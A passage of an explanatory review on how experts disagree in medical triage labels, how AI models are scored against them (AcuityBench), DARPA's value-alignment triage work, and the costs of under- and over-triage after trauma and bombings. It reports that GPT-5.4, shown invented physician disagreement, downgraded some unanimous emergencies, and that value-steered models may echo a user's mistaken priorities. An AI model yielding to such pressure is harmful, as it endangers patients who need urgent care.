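Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by averaging the agreement over all pairs of raters. The raters can differ from case to case, but every case must have the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some ratings are missing, and researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. Alpha equals one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For the two doctors above, it is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is usually the better choice with four or five urgency levels, because researchers can make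 "emergency" against "stay at home" count for much more than a difference of one level.

None of these statistics measures whether the experts are right. Two doctors with the same mistaken belief about chest pain can have a kappa of 1.

### Combining several answers into one label

Most researchers want a single label per case, and the simplest way to get one is a majority vote. When the labels have an order, researchers can take the median instead, but the median can be an answer that hardly anyone gave. If two physicians would keep a patient at home, one would book an appointment within weeks and two would send the patient to the emergency department, the median is the appointment, which only one of the five chose.

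Some researchers pass split cases to an adjudicator, often a more senior expert, or ask the panel to discuss them until it agrees. Both methods work well when the disagreement comes from a mistake, since a physician who overlooked a symptom will usually accept the correction. Neither can supply information missing from the notes, and the agreed label may be only the opinion of the most confident panelist.

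Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical alternative in 1979, which gives more weight to reliable raters even though nobody knows the right answers. It works like this:

1. Take the majority answer as the provisional truth for each case.
2. For each rater, tabulate how often they give each answer when the provisional truth is "urgent" and when it is "not urgent".
3. Use those tables to recalculate the probability that each case is urgent.
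4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Weighting experts' answers by their accuracy can overturn a majority vote. Suppose one nurse recognises 90% of urgent cases and 95% of non-urgent ones, while two others each recognise 50% of urgent cases and 90% of non-urgent ones. The first nurse calls a case urgent and the other two call it non-urgent. This pattern of answers comes up 22.5% of the time when a case is urgent (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 4% of the time when it isn't (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one case in five is urgent overall, this one has a 58% chance of being urgent, even though most of the nurses said it wasn't.

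Combining experts' labels with an iterative method often gives nearly the same result as a majority vote. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) compared the two methods on 204 images in which four dermatologists had marked the visual signs of a common skin cancer. The resulting labels matched almost exactly on 200 of the images. Pairs of dermatologists matched that closely on only 95 to 159 images, and one of the four differed from each of the others on about half. Having several dermatologists mattered far more than how the researchers combined their labels.

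In its basic form, the method also makes two strong assumptions, that all urgent cases are equally easy to recognise and that raters make their mistakes independently. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), which uses tables of this kind to simulate dermatologists, acknowledges that real disagreement depends on the individual image. *STABLEVAL* (2026) relaxes the first assumption by also estimating how ambiguous each case is. But if most of a panel makes the same mistake, the calculation will underestimate the accuracy of the few people who are right.

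Disagreement about values is a bigger problem for this approach, because it treats all disagreement as error. A physician might send more people to hospital because she thinks a missed bleed is far worse than a wasted evening. The calculation will then estimate that she has low specificity and give her answers less weight, although she may have read every case correctly.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

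Researchers can keep every expert's answer and score an AI system against all of them. If three of five physicians chose one level and two chose the next, a system that agrees with the three gets 60% for that case instead of 100%.

Stutz and colleagues developed a more careful version for skin conditions, later published as *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*. They estimated how plausible each diagnosis was from what the dermatologists had written, then adjusted the usual accuracy scores to match. The right answer was significantly uncertain in most cases. Ordinary scoring, which treats one combined label as certain, could overestimate performance by several percentage points.

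In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz and colleagues studied systems that list possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that the list will include the right one a certain share of the time. They treated the majority label as the truth and tuned the lists to include it 72% of the time. When they checked the lists against the experts' own answers, coverage fell short by 10% on average.

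Scoring against a single label also rewards overconfidence. If a panel splits 60–40 between two levels, a system that gives the majority level a probability of 100% will score better than one that states the true split. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) makes this criticism of medical machine-learning tests in general. It notes that even tissue examination, the usual gold standard in dermatology, produces only moderate agreement.

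Matching the spread of the experts' answers is a good target for the probabilities a system states, but a poor one for its advice. A system could match a split panel by telling 40% of people with identical symptoms to stay at home and the rest to go to hospital. When the experts disagree because the message leaves out information, the best response is often to ask for it, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

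All these methods require each expert's individual answers, but datasets don't always keep them separate. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares AI models with individual dermatologists by leaving one dermatologist out of the reference standard at a time. The public dataset combined three dermatologists' diagnoses in one list, so the researchers had to infer where each dermatologist's answers began from the points where the stated confidence went up.

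### How AcuityBench sorts its cases

AcuityBench applies several of these ideas to AI triage. It contains 914 cases from five public collections, including test conversations with chatbots, patients' Reddit posts and short written cases. For every case, the question is what level of care the person should seek: A (stay at home), B (a routine appointment in the next few weeks), C (an urgent appointment in the next day or two) or D (the emergency department, immediately).

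Linzmayer and colleagues reused labels from the original collections for 247 cases. Twenty emergency physicians rated the other 667, and each of these cases received five independent ratings. A physician who found two adjacent levels equally reasonable could choose both, for example C/D. The median rating became the label, and cases with a double label are edge cases.

The researchers then measured disagreement by squaring the distance in levels between each pair of the five ratings, so A against D counts nine times as much as C against D. A double label counts as agreeing with either of its levels. They called a case "ambiguous" if the average over all pairs exceeded 0.75, and "consensus" otherwise.

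| Cases | Number | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All rated cases | 667 | 0.545 |
| Consensus | 450 | 0.863 |
| Ambiguous | 217 | 0.041 |

An alpha of 0.041 means that two physicians reading the same ambiguous case differed almost as much as two physicians reading different ambiguous cases. The gap between 0.863 and 0.041 arises partly because the researchers sorted the cases by how much the physicians disagreed, so 0.545 is the better summary of how well emergency physicians agree on such cases.

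A case can also count as "consensus" when physicians are almost evenly split. Suppose three physicians choose C and two choose D. Six of the ten pairs differ, each by one level, so the average distance is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus with the label C. An AI system that answers D is then counted as over-triaging the patient, even though two of the five physicians gave the same answer. If four physicians choose C and one chooses A, the average is 1.6 and the case is ambiguous. One outlying rating can therefore remove a case on which the other four physicians agree, while a case stays in when they split three to two over whether the patient needs the emergency department tonight.

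All the physicians came from one university's emergency medicine department, so they probably share habits that physicians elsewhere don't. Linzmayer and colleagues expect that other specialties might draw the lines differently, particularly for less urgent patients.

### AI models on the ambiguous cases

In April 2026, Linzmayer and colleagues gave every case to 12 language models five times each and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the physicians'. Newer models have since replaced the strongest of these. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of levels a model's answers would have to move to match the physicians'. On the ambiguous cases, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, does not depend on the order of the levels. It is zero for identical spreads and 0.69 for spreads that don't overlap, and the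 models scored between 0.25 and 0.33.

Linzmayer and colleagues correctly conclude that no model closely matches the physicians, but samples of five are small enough that chance alone would produce some of the difference. If physicians were equally likely to give any of the four answers and a model copied that spread perfectly, five answers from each would still differ by about 0.66 levels on average. A model that always answered C would differ by 1.0. The models' distances are therefore less bad than they look, though they are closer to 1.0 than to 0.66.

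The models' overconfidence is clearer when the researchers pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 91% of the ambiguous cases, more than half of the pooled answers fell on one urgency level, whereas the physicians' ratings were that concentrated in only 8%. The pooled answers were also about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians' on average.

In another test, the researchers replaced one physician at a time with a model's most common answer. Alpha rose with every model, from 0.041 to as much as 0.137 with GPT-5-mini, which means the models agreed with the remaining physicians better than the physicians they replaced did. This may not reflect good judgment, since a rater who avoids extreme answers tends to agree better with a divided panel. The swap changed the panel's median in 32% to 39% of substitutions, depending on the model. Swapping in another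 physician might change the median just as often on cases this disputed, and without that comparison it is hard to tell whether these rates are high.

The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as an adjudicator. After seeing the physicians' ratings, it changed its answer in 70 of the 217 ambiguous cases, to a less urgent level in 39 and a more urgent one in 31. Where one level had the most physician votes, it chose a different level almost half the time.

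To find out whether the physicians' ratings could mislead GPT-5.4, Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 cases on which all the physicians had agreed and showed the model invented disagreements. It still gave the right answer in 18 of the 20 cases where every physician had said to stay at home. But in six of the 20 cases that every physician considered an emergency, it chose a less urgent level, including one "stay at home". They conclude that the model relied mostly on the case itself. Some of the six errors might have happened without the false ratings, but the result is still a good reason to have adjudicators record their own answer before seeing anyone else's.

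Finally, an emergency physician from outside the panel reviewed 20 cases. These were the ones in which the panel's ratings ran all the way from A to D and GPT-5.4 had changed its answer after seeing them. The reviewer chose a level, wrote down what made the case uncertain, and then rated GPT-5.4's description of the uncertainty without knowing where it came from. The descriptions scored at least 4 out of 5 in every case, and 4.75 on average. Yet the reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4's chosen level in only 10 cases, and with the panel's median in 6. (This comparison is a little unfair to the panel. At least six of the medians were double labels, which the reviewer's single letter couldn't match.)

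In one case, a woman had walked through a doorway near a bat and was worried about rabies. Both the reviewer and GPT-5.4 thought the answer depended on whether the bat could have touched her. The reviewer would have let her stay at home, and GPT-5.4 would have sent her to the emergency department. In the case of the unequal pupils, the reviewer chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose home. They had identified the same missing fact and disagreed about what to do without it. One reviewer and 20 unusual cases can't establish much, but we would expect this if some of the panel's disagreement came from how bad the physicians thought each kind of mistake would be.

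### What the headline score leaves out

AcuityBench excludes both the ambiguous cases and the edge cases from its main accuracy score, which leaves 527 of the 914 cases. On those, the models scored between 53% and 85% when they chose from the four levels.

| Source of cases | All | In the accuracy score | Edge | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (chatbot conversations) | 369 | 250 | 58 | 61 |
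| Reddit posts | 362 | 180 | 49 | 133 |
| Ramaswamy (written cases) | 78 | 44 | 34 | 0 |
| Messages to a clinic (synthetic) | 60 | 19 | 23 | 18 |
| Semigran (written cases) | 45 | 34 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 914 | 527 | 170 | 217 |

Leaving out the ambiguous cases makes sense for a score that needs one right answer, but it removes half of the Reddit posts. In these posts, real patients described their own problems, so they are probably the closest to what people type into a chatbot. None of the written cases from Ramaswamy are labeled ambiguous, but only because the researchers reused the existing labels and never sent these cases to the panel.

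Removing the ambiguous cases also changes what the test measures. Half of the 527 remaining cases are emergencies (level D), while the median rating was D in only 11% of the ambiguous cases. A high score therefore depends heavily on recognising emergencies that most physicians would also recognise.

Edge cases reveal a model's priorities in a way that an accuracy score can't, because either of two urgency levels is acceptable. A model that consistently picks the more urgent level makes no errors on these cases, but it will send many more people to hospital than one that picks the less urgent level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one of the two acceptable levels, it picked the more urgent one 75% of the time, compared with 37% for GPT-5-mini.

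Dropping disputed cases can change how AI compares with experts. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports how often an AI system and dermatologists had the right skin condition among their first three guesses. In one of two datasets, the AI was right in 82% of the cases on which a three-person panel was unanimous, and dermatologists in 92%. When all three panel members disagreed, the figures were 63% and 62%. Keeping only the unanimous cases would make the AI look clearly worse and leave out the near tie on disputed ones. That near tie may partly result from unreliable labels, which make good and bad judges look more alike. In the other dataset, the dermatologists were ahead on both kinds of case.

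Evaluators can score accuracy on the clear cases and report the other cases separately. For edge cases, they can report how often the system gives one of the two acceptable answers and which of the two it gives more often. For ambiguous cases, they can compare the system's stated probabilities with the panel's ratings and report how often the system gives an answer that no physician gave.

### Disagreement about values: DARPA's In the Moment

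DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the In the Moment programme for decisions on which experts may never agree. Its announcement gave the example of two seasoned military leaders who face the same situation and choose differently (DARPA, 2022). The programme set out to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted people. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the planned result as an alignment score between a human and an algorithm. The programme then tests whether a higher score makes people trust the algorithm, which Turek defines as being willing to hand it difficult decisions.

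Researchers first have to describe how people differ. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, did this with six attributes based on earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios, each with several defensible answers, and labelled the answers as high or low on an attribute.

| Attribute | Someone who scores high... | Scenarios |
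|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules, even when this seems to waste time | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable result, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
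| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if some get no care | 21 |

Hu and colleagues measure alignment accuracy against a chosen target, such as "high fairness". The model scores 1 for a scenario if its answer has that label and 0 if it doesn't. They average the scores within each attribute and then average the six attributes. Because there are only three protocol scenarios, each counts as much as seven utilitarianism scenarios, and the overall figure is rather sensitive to the model's answers on those three.

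The models were small even for 2024. Without instructions, Llama 2 13B chose the "high" answer 49% of the time and the "low" answer 51%. With a written description of the target attribute, it matched high targets 80% of the time and low targets 76%. The researchers then asked it about each scenario five times with the target instruction and five times with the opposite one, counting answers given under the opposite instruction as votes against those choices. This raised the figures to 83% and 86%. Falcon 7B stayed below 50% on both even with this method, so not every model could follow such instructions. The labels were meant to be obvious to a human reader, so this mainly tests whether a model can recognise a described value and act on it.

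Later work in the programme used real medics. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and four attributes:

- Merit focus: how much someone favours patients who are not to blame for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how much someone favours patients from their own military unit.
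- Personal safety: how much someone protects themselves when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay: whether someone looks for more casualties or keeps treating the ones already found.

The medics first answered scenarios that measured their own attributes. They then saw decisions by several AIs, some set to resemble them and some set to differ, and rated how much they trusted each one. Closer alignment correlated only weakly with trust, at 0.22 when the AI varied on one attribute and 0.23 when it varied on several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When the medics had to choose between an aligned AI and an unadjusted one, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

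The two results are consistent, since even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. But choosing one AI over another is different from delegating a decision that the medic could make alone. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by one of DARPA's contractors, the programme aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. The forced choices don't show how close the programme is to that target.

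The UK's defence laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials with DARPA in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants read the decisions of a lead "medic" and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. This design is useful because it separates trust in the priorities from feelings about AI. The announcement, from March 2026, gives no results. DARPA (2023) had planned to move from small units to mass-casualty triage in the second phase, but Kitware reports that this phase extends the work to cybersecurity.

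### Agreeing with someone who is wrong

Even a trusted person can be wrong. In ALIGN's example, the language model originally treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When the researchers instruct it to value moral desert highly, it treats the other person first, and its stated reason is that this person has more "moral merit". A medic who shares that view would find the model perfectly aligned, even though the thief might die waiting for treatment.

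Some of the programme's attributes also describe preferences that medics aren't supposed to act on. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so medics may not put their own unit first. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that anyone who builds a steerable model has to decide which attributes users may steer. Alignment scores can't be the basis for that decision, because a model that faithfully copies a preference scores equally well whether the preference is good or bad.

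Other attributes look like values but partly reflect beliefs about facts. Whether to keep treating a casualty or search for more depends on how many people have not been found and how badly hurt they are. If a medic always stays with his current patient because he underestimates the number of undiscovered casualties, an AI aligned with him will repeat his mistake.

The trust results don't resolve the objection either. In these experiments the AI resembled the participant, so they mostly show that people trust those who agree with them. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI's triage decision matched the participant's own. The participants had little reason to think their own decisions were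 good. Agreement can therefore raise trust without improving decisions, and it deprives the user of a second opinion that might have caught an error.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, explain why an agent's accuracy matters as well as its values. In one of their examples, a person must choose between two options and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The right option gains 1 and the wrong one loses 1, so her expected gain is zero. An agent with the same values but better information picks the right option each time, so handing over the decision is worth 1 to her. If she would always have chosen the first option, the agent would agree with her only half the time, and a score based on matching choices would penalise it for using its better information.

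Herrmann and colleagues also prove that handing over every possible decision to an agent is rational only if the agent's values match one's own almost perfectly. But for one limited type of decision, better accuracy can make up for a considerable difference in values. A medic might sensibly rely on an AI that is excellent at spotting internal bleeding even if its views on risk differ from hers.

Still, some choices have no agreed answer, such as whether to accept a small risk to many patients to save one. For these, it is reasonable to aim to match a responsible person's priorities, and better than relying on whatever priorities a model picked up in training. The programme's methods also make those priorities visible, so that a hospital or an army can debate them before using the system.

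*From Talk to Triage* recommends evaluating both an AI's values and its actions. In triage, researchers could do this by adding cases where experts agree about the medical need and testing the AI on them at every attribute setting. An AI set to favour moral merit might treat a thief second, and people can disagree about whether it should. But if that setting also makes the AI rate the thief's wounds as less serious, it is making a factual error, which a difference in values can't justify.

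## What each error costs in trauma care and disasters

Disagreements over the severity of each kind of triage error are partly factual. Researchers can study how many patients die because a paramedic underestimated their injuries, and what happens when a trauma centre fills with people who could have waited.

The cost ratio is the harm of one missed urgent case divided by the harm of one false alarm. With a ratio of 10, a new triage rule that finds one more urgent patient is an improvement if it causes eight more false alarms, but not if it causes twelve more. Doctors rarely state a ratio. They usually set limits on the two error rates, so anyone who needs a ratio has to work it out from those limits.

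### The 5% and 35% limits

The best-known limits come from the American College of Surgeons. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the College accepts under-triage of 5% and over-triage of 25% to 35% among trauma patients.

*Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) reports that trauma surgeons at the time generally believed that reducing under-triage to zero required about 50% over-triage, which they accepted to avoid missing injuries. Under-triage could kill people, whereas over-triage on an ordinary day was mainly an administrative and economic problem. The College's limits reflect the same priorities. They look more like professional judgment than the result of a calculation, which would have produced different limits for different groups of patients.

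The share of alerts that can be false within these limits depends on how many of the injured have major trauma. Among the English ambulance patients described below, 3.1% did, or 31 in every 1,000. For 1,000 such patients, a triage tool that just meets the limits, with 95% sensitivity and 65% specificity, would find 29 of the 31 and raise 339 false alarms among the other 969. Only 29 of its 368 alerts, or 8%, would be correct.

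The limits are much harder to meet if over-triage means the share of alerts that are false, as it often does in hospital studies. The tool above would then have an over-triage rate of 92%. To lower that to 35% without missing more patients, it would need a specificity of about 98%. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* reports over-triage, as a share of activations, of 81% to 95% at four trauma centres. A system could produce rates that high and still meet the College's limit under the other definition of over-triage.

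### Twenty-two tools in England

English paramedics take seriously injured patients to a major trauma centre, driving past a nearer hospital if necessary, and call ahead so that a team is waiting. They use a triage tool, a checklist of vital signs and injuries, to decide who qualifies. In the Major Trauma Triage Study, Fuller and colleagues tested 22 such tools on the records of four regional ambulance services from November 2019 to February 2020.

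The study included a random sample of adults with more than trivial injuries, plus every other patient from the same months who met an expert definition of major trauma and whose records could be matched. This gave 2,607 patients, 928 of them with major trauma. The extra cases make the estimates of sensitivity more precise, but the prevalence has to come from the random sample alone, in which 54 of 1,733 patients (3.1%) had major trauma. Most patients were elderly, and the most common cause of injury was a fall from standing height.

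Four tools had the highest specificity for their level of sensitivity. Three were new tools from the study, designed to be specific, sensitive or balanced between the two. The table applies all four tools' published results to 1,000 patients at 3.1% prevalence.

| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 10% | 99% | 3 | 28 | 8 | 28% |
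| MATTS specific | 37% | 95% | 12 | 19 | 47 | 20% |
| MATTS balanced | 58% | 87% | 18 | 13 | 126 | 12% |
| MATTS sensitive | 72% | 76% | 22 | 9 | 235 | 9% |
| A tool that just met the limits | 95% | 65% | 29 | 2 | 339 | 8% |

No real tool came close to the figures in the last row. Fuller and colleagues conclude that the College's targets are unrealistic for paramedics, who see patients soon after the injury, with little equipment and often in bad conditions.

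The study recommends the specific tool to anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false alarms for each real case found. Those bounds fit a prevalence of about 2.5%, as do the study's weighted figures for the share of alerts that are real. At a prevalence of 3.1%, the bounds would be about 5 and 12. A health service willing to accept 14 false alarms per real case should therefore choose the specific tool at 2.5% and the balanced one at 3.1%, even though the tools and the harm of each error are the same.

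When 3.1% of the injured have major trauma, a tool that just met the College's limits would add about 16 false alarms for each extra patient it found, compared with the specific tool. Preferring it therefore means treating a missed patient as at least 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% had major trauma, the figure would be about 2. So fixed limits on the two rates imply a different weighting of the two errors when the prevalence of major trauma changes.

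The count of missed patients also gives every miss equal weight. The study's results imply that the specific tool had a sensitivity of about 64% for patients who needed urgent intervention, compared with 37% for major trauma overall. So the patients it missed were mostly people with serious injuries who did not need immediate surgery or a breathing tube. They may still have been better off at a trauma centre, but a ratio based on patients who are bleeding to death would exaggerate the harm of missing them.

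These figures describe the checklists alone. Paramedics also use their own judgment, which Fuller and colleagues expect to raise sensitivity and slightly lower specificity. The panel that designed the new tools revised its work after seeing early validation results, so a test on new patients would be more convincing.

### The price of finding one more patient

According to Fuller and colleagues, economic evaluations have consistently found that the College's targets are not cost-effective and that triage should favour specificity. One evaluation they cite, *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, reports more mixed results.

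It simulates using each of nine triage tools to send injured patients in England to a major trauma centre or a local hospital, and estimates the patients' lifetime costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a health score, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is equivalent to death. English health authorities will usually pay £20,000 for one, and sometimes up to £30,000. Near the lower figure, the best choice was a tool that found only 28.4% of severely injured patients (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled out severe injury in 88.6% of the others (its specificity). Near the upper figure, it was a tool with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 62.8%.

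The two cases differ only in the price put on a year in good health, and that difference raises the best sensitivity from under a third to seven-eighths. The evaluation therefore doesn't support a general preference for specificity, though even the more sensitive tool misses one severely injured patient in eight, well over the College's limit.

To calculate the harm of missing a severely injured patient, the model uses an estimate from US research that these patients are 1.25 times as likely to die within 30 days if they are treated only at a local hospital. A patient with a 10% risk of death at a trauma centre would have a 12.5% risk at a local hospital, which means one extra death for every 40 patients who stay there. But the model also assumes that local hospitals transfer about a third of missed patients to a trauma centre, where they get the full benefit despite the delay. This lowers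 the estimate to one extra death for roughly every 60 missed patients.

At 16 false alarms per extra patient found, this would mean nearly 1,000 false alarms for each early death prevented. The estimate is crude because it mixes two definitions of serious injury and leaves out later deaths and disability. A society might well accept 1,000 unnecessary journeys to save a life, but the figure helps explain why economists and surgeons could disagree.

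Prevalence matters again here. In the simulated population, 9.1% of patients were severely injured, and switching from the less sensitive tool to the more sensitive one added about 4 false alarms per extra severely injured patient found. At a prevalence of 3.1%, the same switch would add about 14. The results also depended on the cost of a trauma centre admission and on whether patients with moderate injuries benefit from going to one. If they do, some of the patients counted as false alarms benefit from being sent there.

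An average over the whole health service also doesn't show who each error harms. Fuller, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Major Trauma Triage Tool Study (MATTS) expert consensus-derived injury assessment tool*, list the consequences. Under-triage delays one patient's treatment and may worsen the outcome. Over-triage keeps ambulances busy, uses up trauma centre resources, delays other patients' access to the emergency department, leaves staff at smaller hospitals with less experience of injuries, and takes people away from their families for no benefit. The patient who suffers most from under-triage is easy to identify afterwards, but most people who wait longer because of over-triage never find out why.

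Those costs grow as hospitals fill up. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, an analysis of trauma triage tools, reports that several UK ambulance services revised theirs during the COVID-19 epidemic to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed. The services kept the revised tools afterwards, which the analysis presents as a sign that they work well. That is weak evidence unless someone has counted the patients the tools missed.

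### Over-triage after bombings

When casualties far outnumber staff, a false alarm can be fatal, because surgeons busy with people who could have waited may not reach someone who is bleeding to death. Frykberg looked for evidence of this in ten bombings or groups of bombings between 1969 and 1995.

He calculated over-triage as the share of survivors sent for immediate care who were not critically injured. He measured the outcome by critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who later died. Counting everyone with minor injuries would have made any response look good.

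| Bombing | Survivors | Critically injured | Over-triage | Critically injured who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford pubs | 64 | 22 | 8% | 0 (0%) |
| Craigavon, Northern Ireland | 339 | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City | 597 | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London | 37 | 10 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires | 200 | 14 | 56% | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham pubs | 119 | 9 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna station | 218 | 48 | 73% | 11 (23%) |
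| Cu Chi, Vietnam | 34 | 3 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, London | 160 | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut barracks | 112 | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

Critical mortality rises almost in a straight line with over-triage, with a correlation of 0.92. Frykberg concludes that over-triage can cause deaths in a disaster. *Mass Casualty Triage*, written by a US committee, cites this finding as a reason the choice of triage system matters.

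The correlation is based on 37 deaths, 11 of them in Bologna. In Cu Chi, one more death would have doubled critical mortality to 67%, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero.

The bombings also differed in ways that affect both rates. The Beirut barracks collapsed and destroyed the aid station inside, snipers fired on the rescuers, and there was no secure hospital nearby. Six of the seven critically injured survivors who died were rescued and treated more than six hours after the blast. Late rescue is a more likely cause of those deaths than crowding by the lightly injured. Frykberg acknowledges that isolation also forces rescuers to over-triage because they have to evacuate everyone. An isolated site can therefore have high over-triage and high mortality even if neither causes the other. However, Beirut and Cu Chi can't explain the whole pattern, because the correlation is still 0.90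 without them.

How each hospital defined "critically injured" may matter more, because the number of critical patients enters both calculations. Suppose doctors send 40 people for immediate care, count 10 as critical, and 2 of the 10 die. Over-triage is 75% and critical mortality is 20%. If the doctors had used a looser definition and counted 20 as critical, over-triage would be 50% and critical mortality 10%, with the same patients and the same care. In Guildford and Craigavon, about a third of survivors counted as critical, a higher share than anywhere else in the table. Those two places also have the lowest over-triage and critical mortality. Their bombs may have caused a different mix of injuries, but differences in definition could produce the same line.

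Frykberg's own review cites some contrary evidence from a computer simulation of a hospital's disaster plan, in which reducing over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes.

### Load and capacity

*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007) simulated a trauma system in which critical and noncritical casualties pass through triage and compete for a limited number of trauma bays with staffed operating rooms. Critical patients become more likely to die as they wait. Higher over-triage increased mortality among critical patients in some simulations, reduced it in others and had mixed effects in the rest, depending on why over-triage was higher.

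Suppose, for example, that 20 people have red tags and 10 of them need one, so over-triage is 50%. If another 20 people with light injuries arrive and also get red tags, over-triage rises to 75% and the critical patients are in a queue twice as long. But if the bomb had been weaker and only 3 people had needed their red tags, with the same 10 false alarms, over-triage would be 77% and the queue would have only 13 people in it. Over-triage can also rise because rescuers have become more cautious and are finding critical patients they would have missed, which helps those patients, at least while there is room for everybody.

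In all the simulations, the number of critical patients relative to treatment capacity affected the death rate among critical patients more than over-triage did. A hospital with ten free trauma bays can take five over-triaged patients with little harm, but the same five could lead to someone's death at a hospital with only two free bays.

Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues (2008), a group that included Frykberg, replied in a commentary that repeated the title and added "The Evidence Says 'Yes'". They objected that casualties in a real disaster don't arrive in an orderly sequence, that few critical patients need the operating room that the model attaches to each trauma bay, and that START is meant for the scene, not the hospital door. They also pointed out that critical mortality rises in the model itself when more non-critical casualties arrive.

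Armstrong and colleagues added later events to the original graph, including the Madrid bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. These cities coped better with over-triage than the older or more rural sites had. Armstrong and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, and maintain that any system will be overwhelmed at some point. That is surely right, but if London could tolerate a level of over-triage that went with many more deaths elsewhere, the harm of a false alarm depends on the city as well as the triage. In their response, Hupert and colleagues accept that over-triage can increase mortality, but say that the relationship isn't linear and depends on the ratio of critical casualties to treatment bays.

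Armstrong and colleagues' best criticism is that the model allows only one triage decision per patient. In practice, staff sort casualties again at the hospital door and at each later stage, so they can catch earlier mistakes. Even in a disaster, a false alarm does little harm if a doctor corrects it within minutes. *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty* describes another computer model, which measures how long a hospital can take in casualties before its trauma teams are saturated. In that model, repeated triage with 80% accuracy postponed saturation about as long as a single round of perfect triage.

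### Counting survivors instead of correct tags

If the harm of an error changes with the number of ambulances, a triage system could take that number into account from the start. According to *Mass Casualty Triage*, the Sacco Triage Method does this with a proprietary computer program that gives each casualty a numerical priority based on their vital signs and the available resources. It aims to maximize the expected number of survivors, which is the sum of everyone's chances of survival.

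Suppose there are two casualties and one ambulance, and a second ambulance will arrive in an hour. The survival chances below are invented for illustration.

| | Leaves now | Leaves in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty A | 50% | 45% |
| Casualty B | 90% | 60% |

Casualty A is in more danger, so a rule that puts the worst injured first would send A first, with 1.10 expected survivors (0.50 + 0.60). Sending B first gives 1.35 (0.90 + 0.45), because waiting lowers B's chance of survival by 0.30 and A's by only 0.05. Sending A first therefore means 0.25 fewer survivors on average. If both ambulances are already there, A and B leave together, and the expected number of survivors is 1.40 regardless of who was ranked first.

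This is a better way to think about the cost of an error than counting wrong tags. A wrong tag does harm only if it changes what happens to somebody, and that harm can be calculated for each incident. Counting correct tags also ignores that two casualties who both deserve a red tag can differ greatly in how much an hour's delay would hurt them.

The calculation, however, needs reliable estimates of how quickly each casualty will deteriorate. The method's creators asked six trauma experts to agree on such estimates for patients in a Pennsylvania registry, then compared the method with START in a simulation. The method saved more people in the simulation, although assessing each casualty took about 45 seconds instead of 30. But the same experts helped develop and validate the method, and the patients had not been in disasters. The comparison therefore shows that the method does well if the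 experts' estimates are right, but those estimates are what most needs testing.

### After a missed case

There is little evidence on what happens to patients after under-triage. *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents*, a German study, cites US research on patients who met the American College of Surgeons' criteria for a full trauma team. Of those who did not get one, 30% died, compared with 21% of those who did. The nine-point gap can't be attributed to the error, because the patients staff overlook differ from those they recognise. In the German study, none of the few under-triaged patients died.

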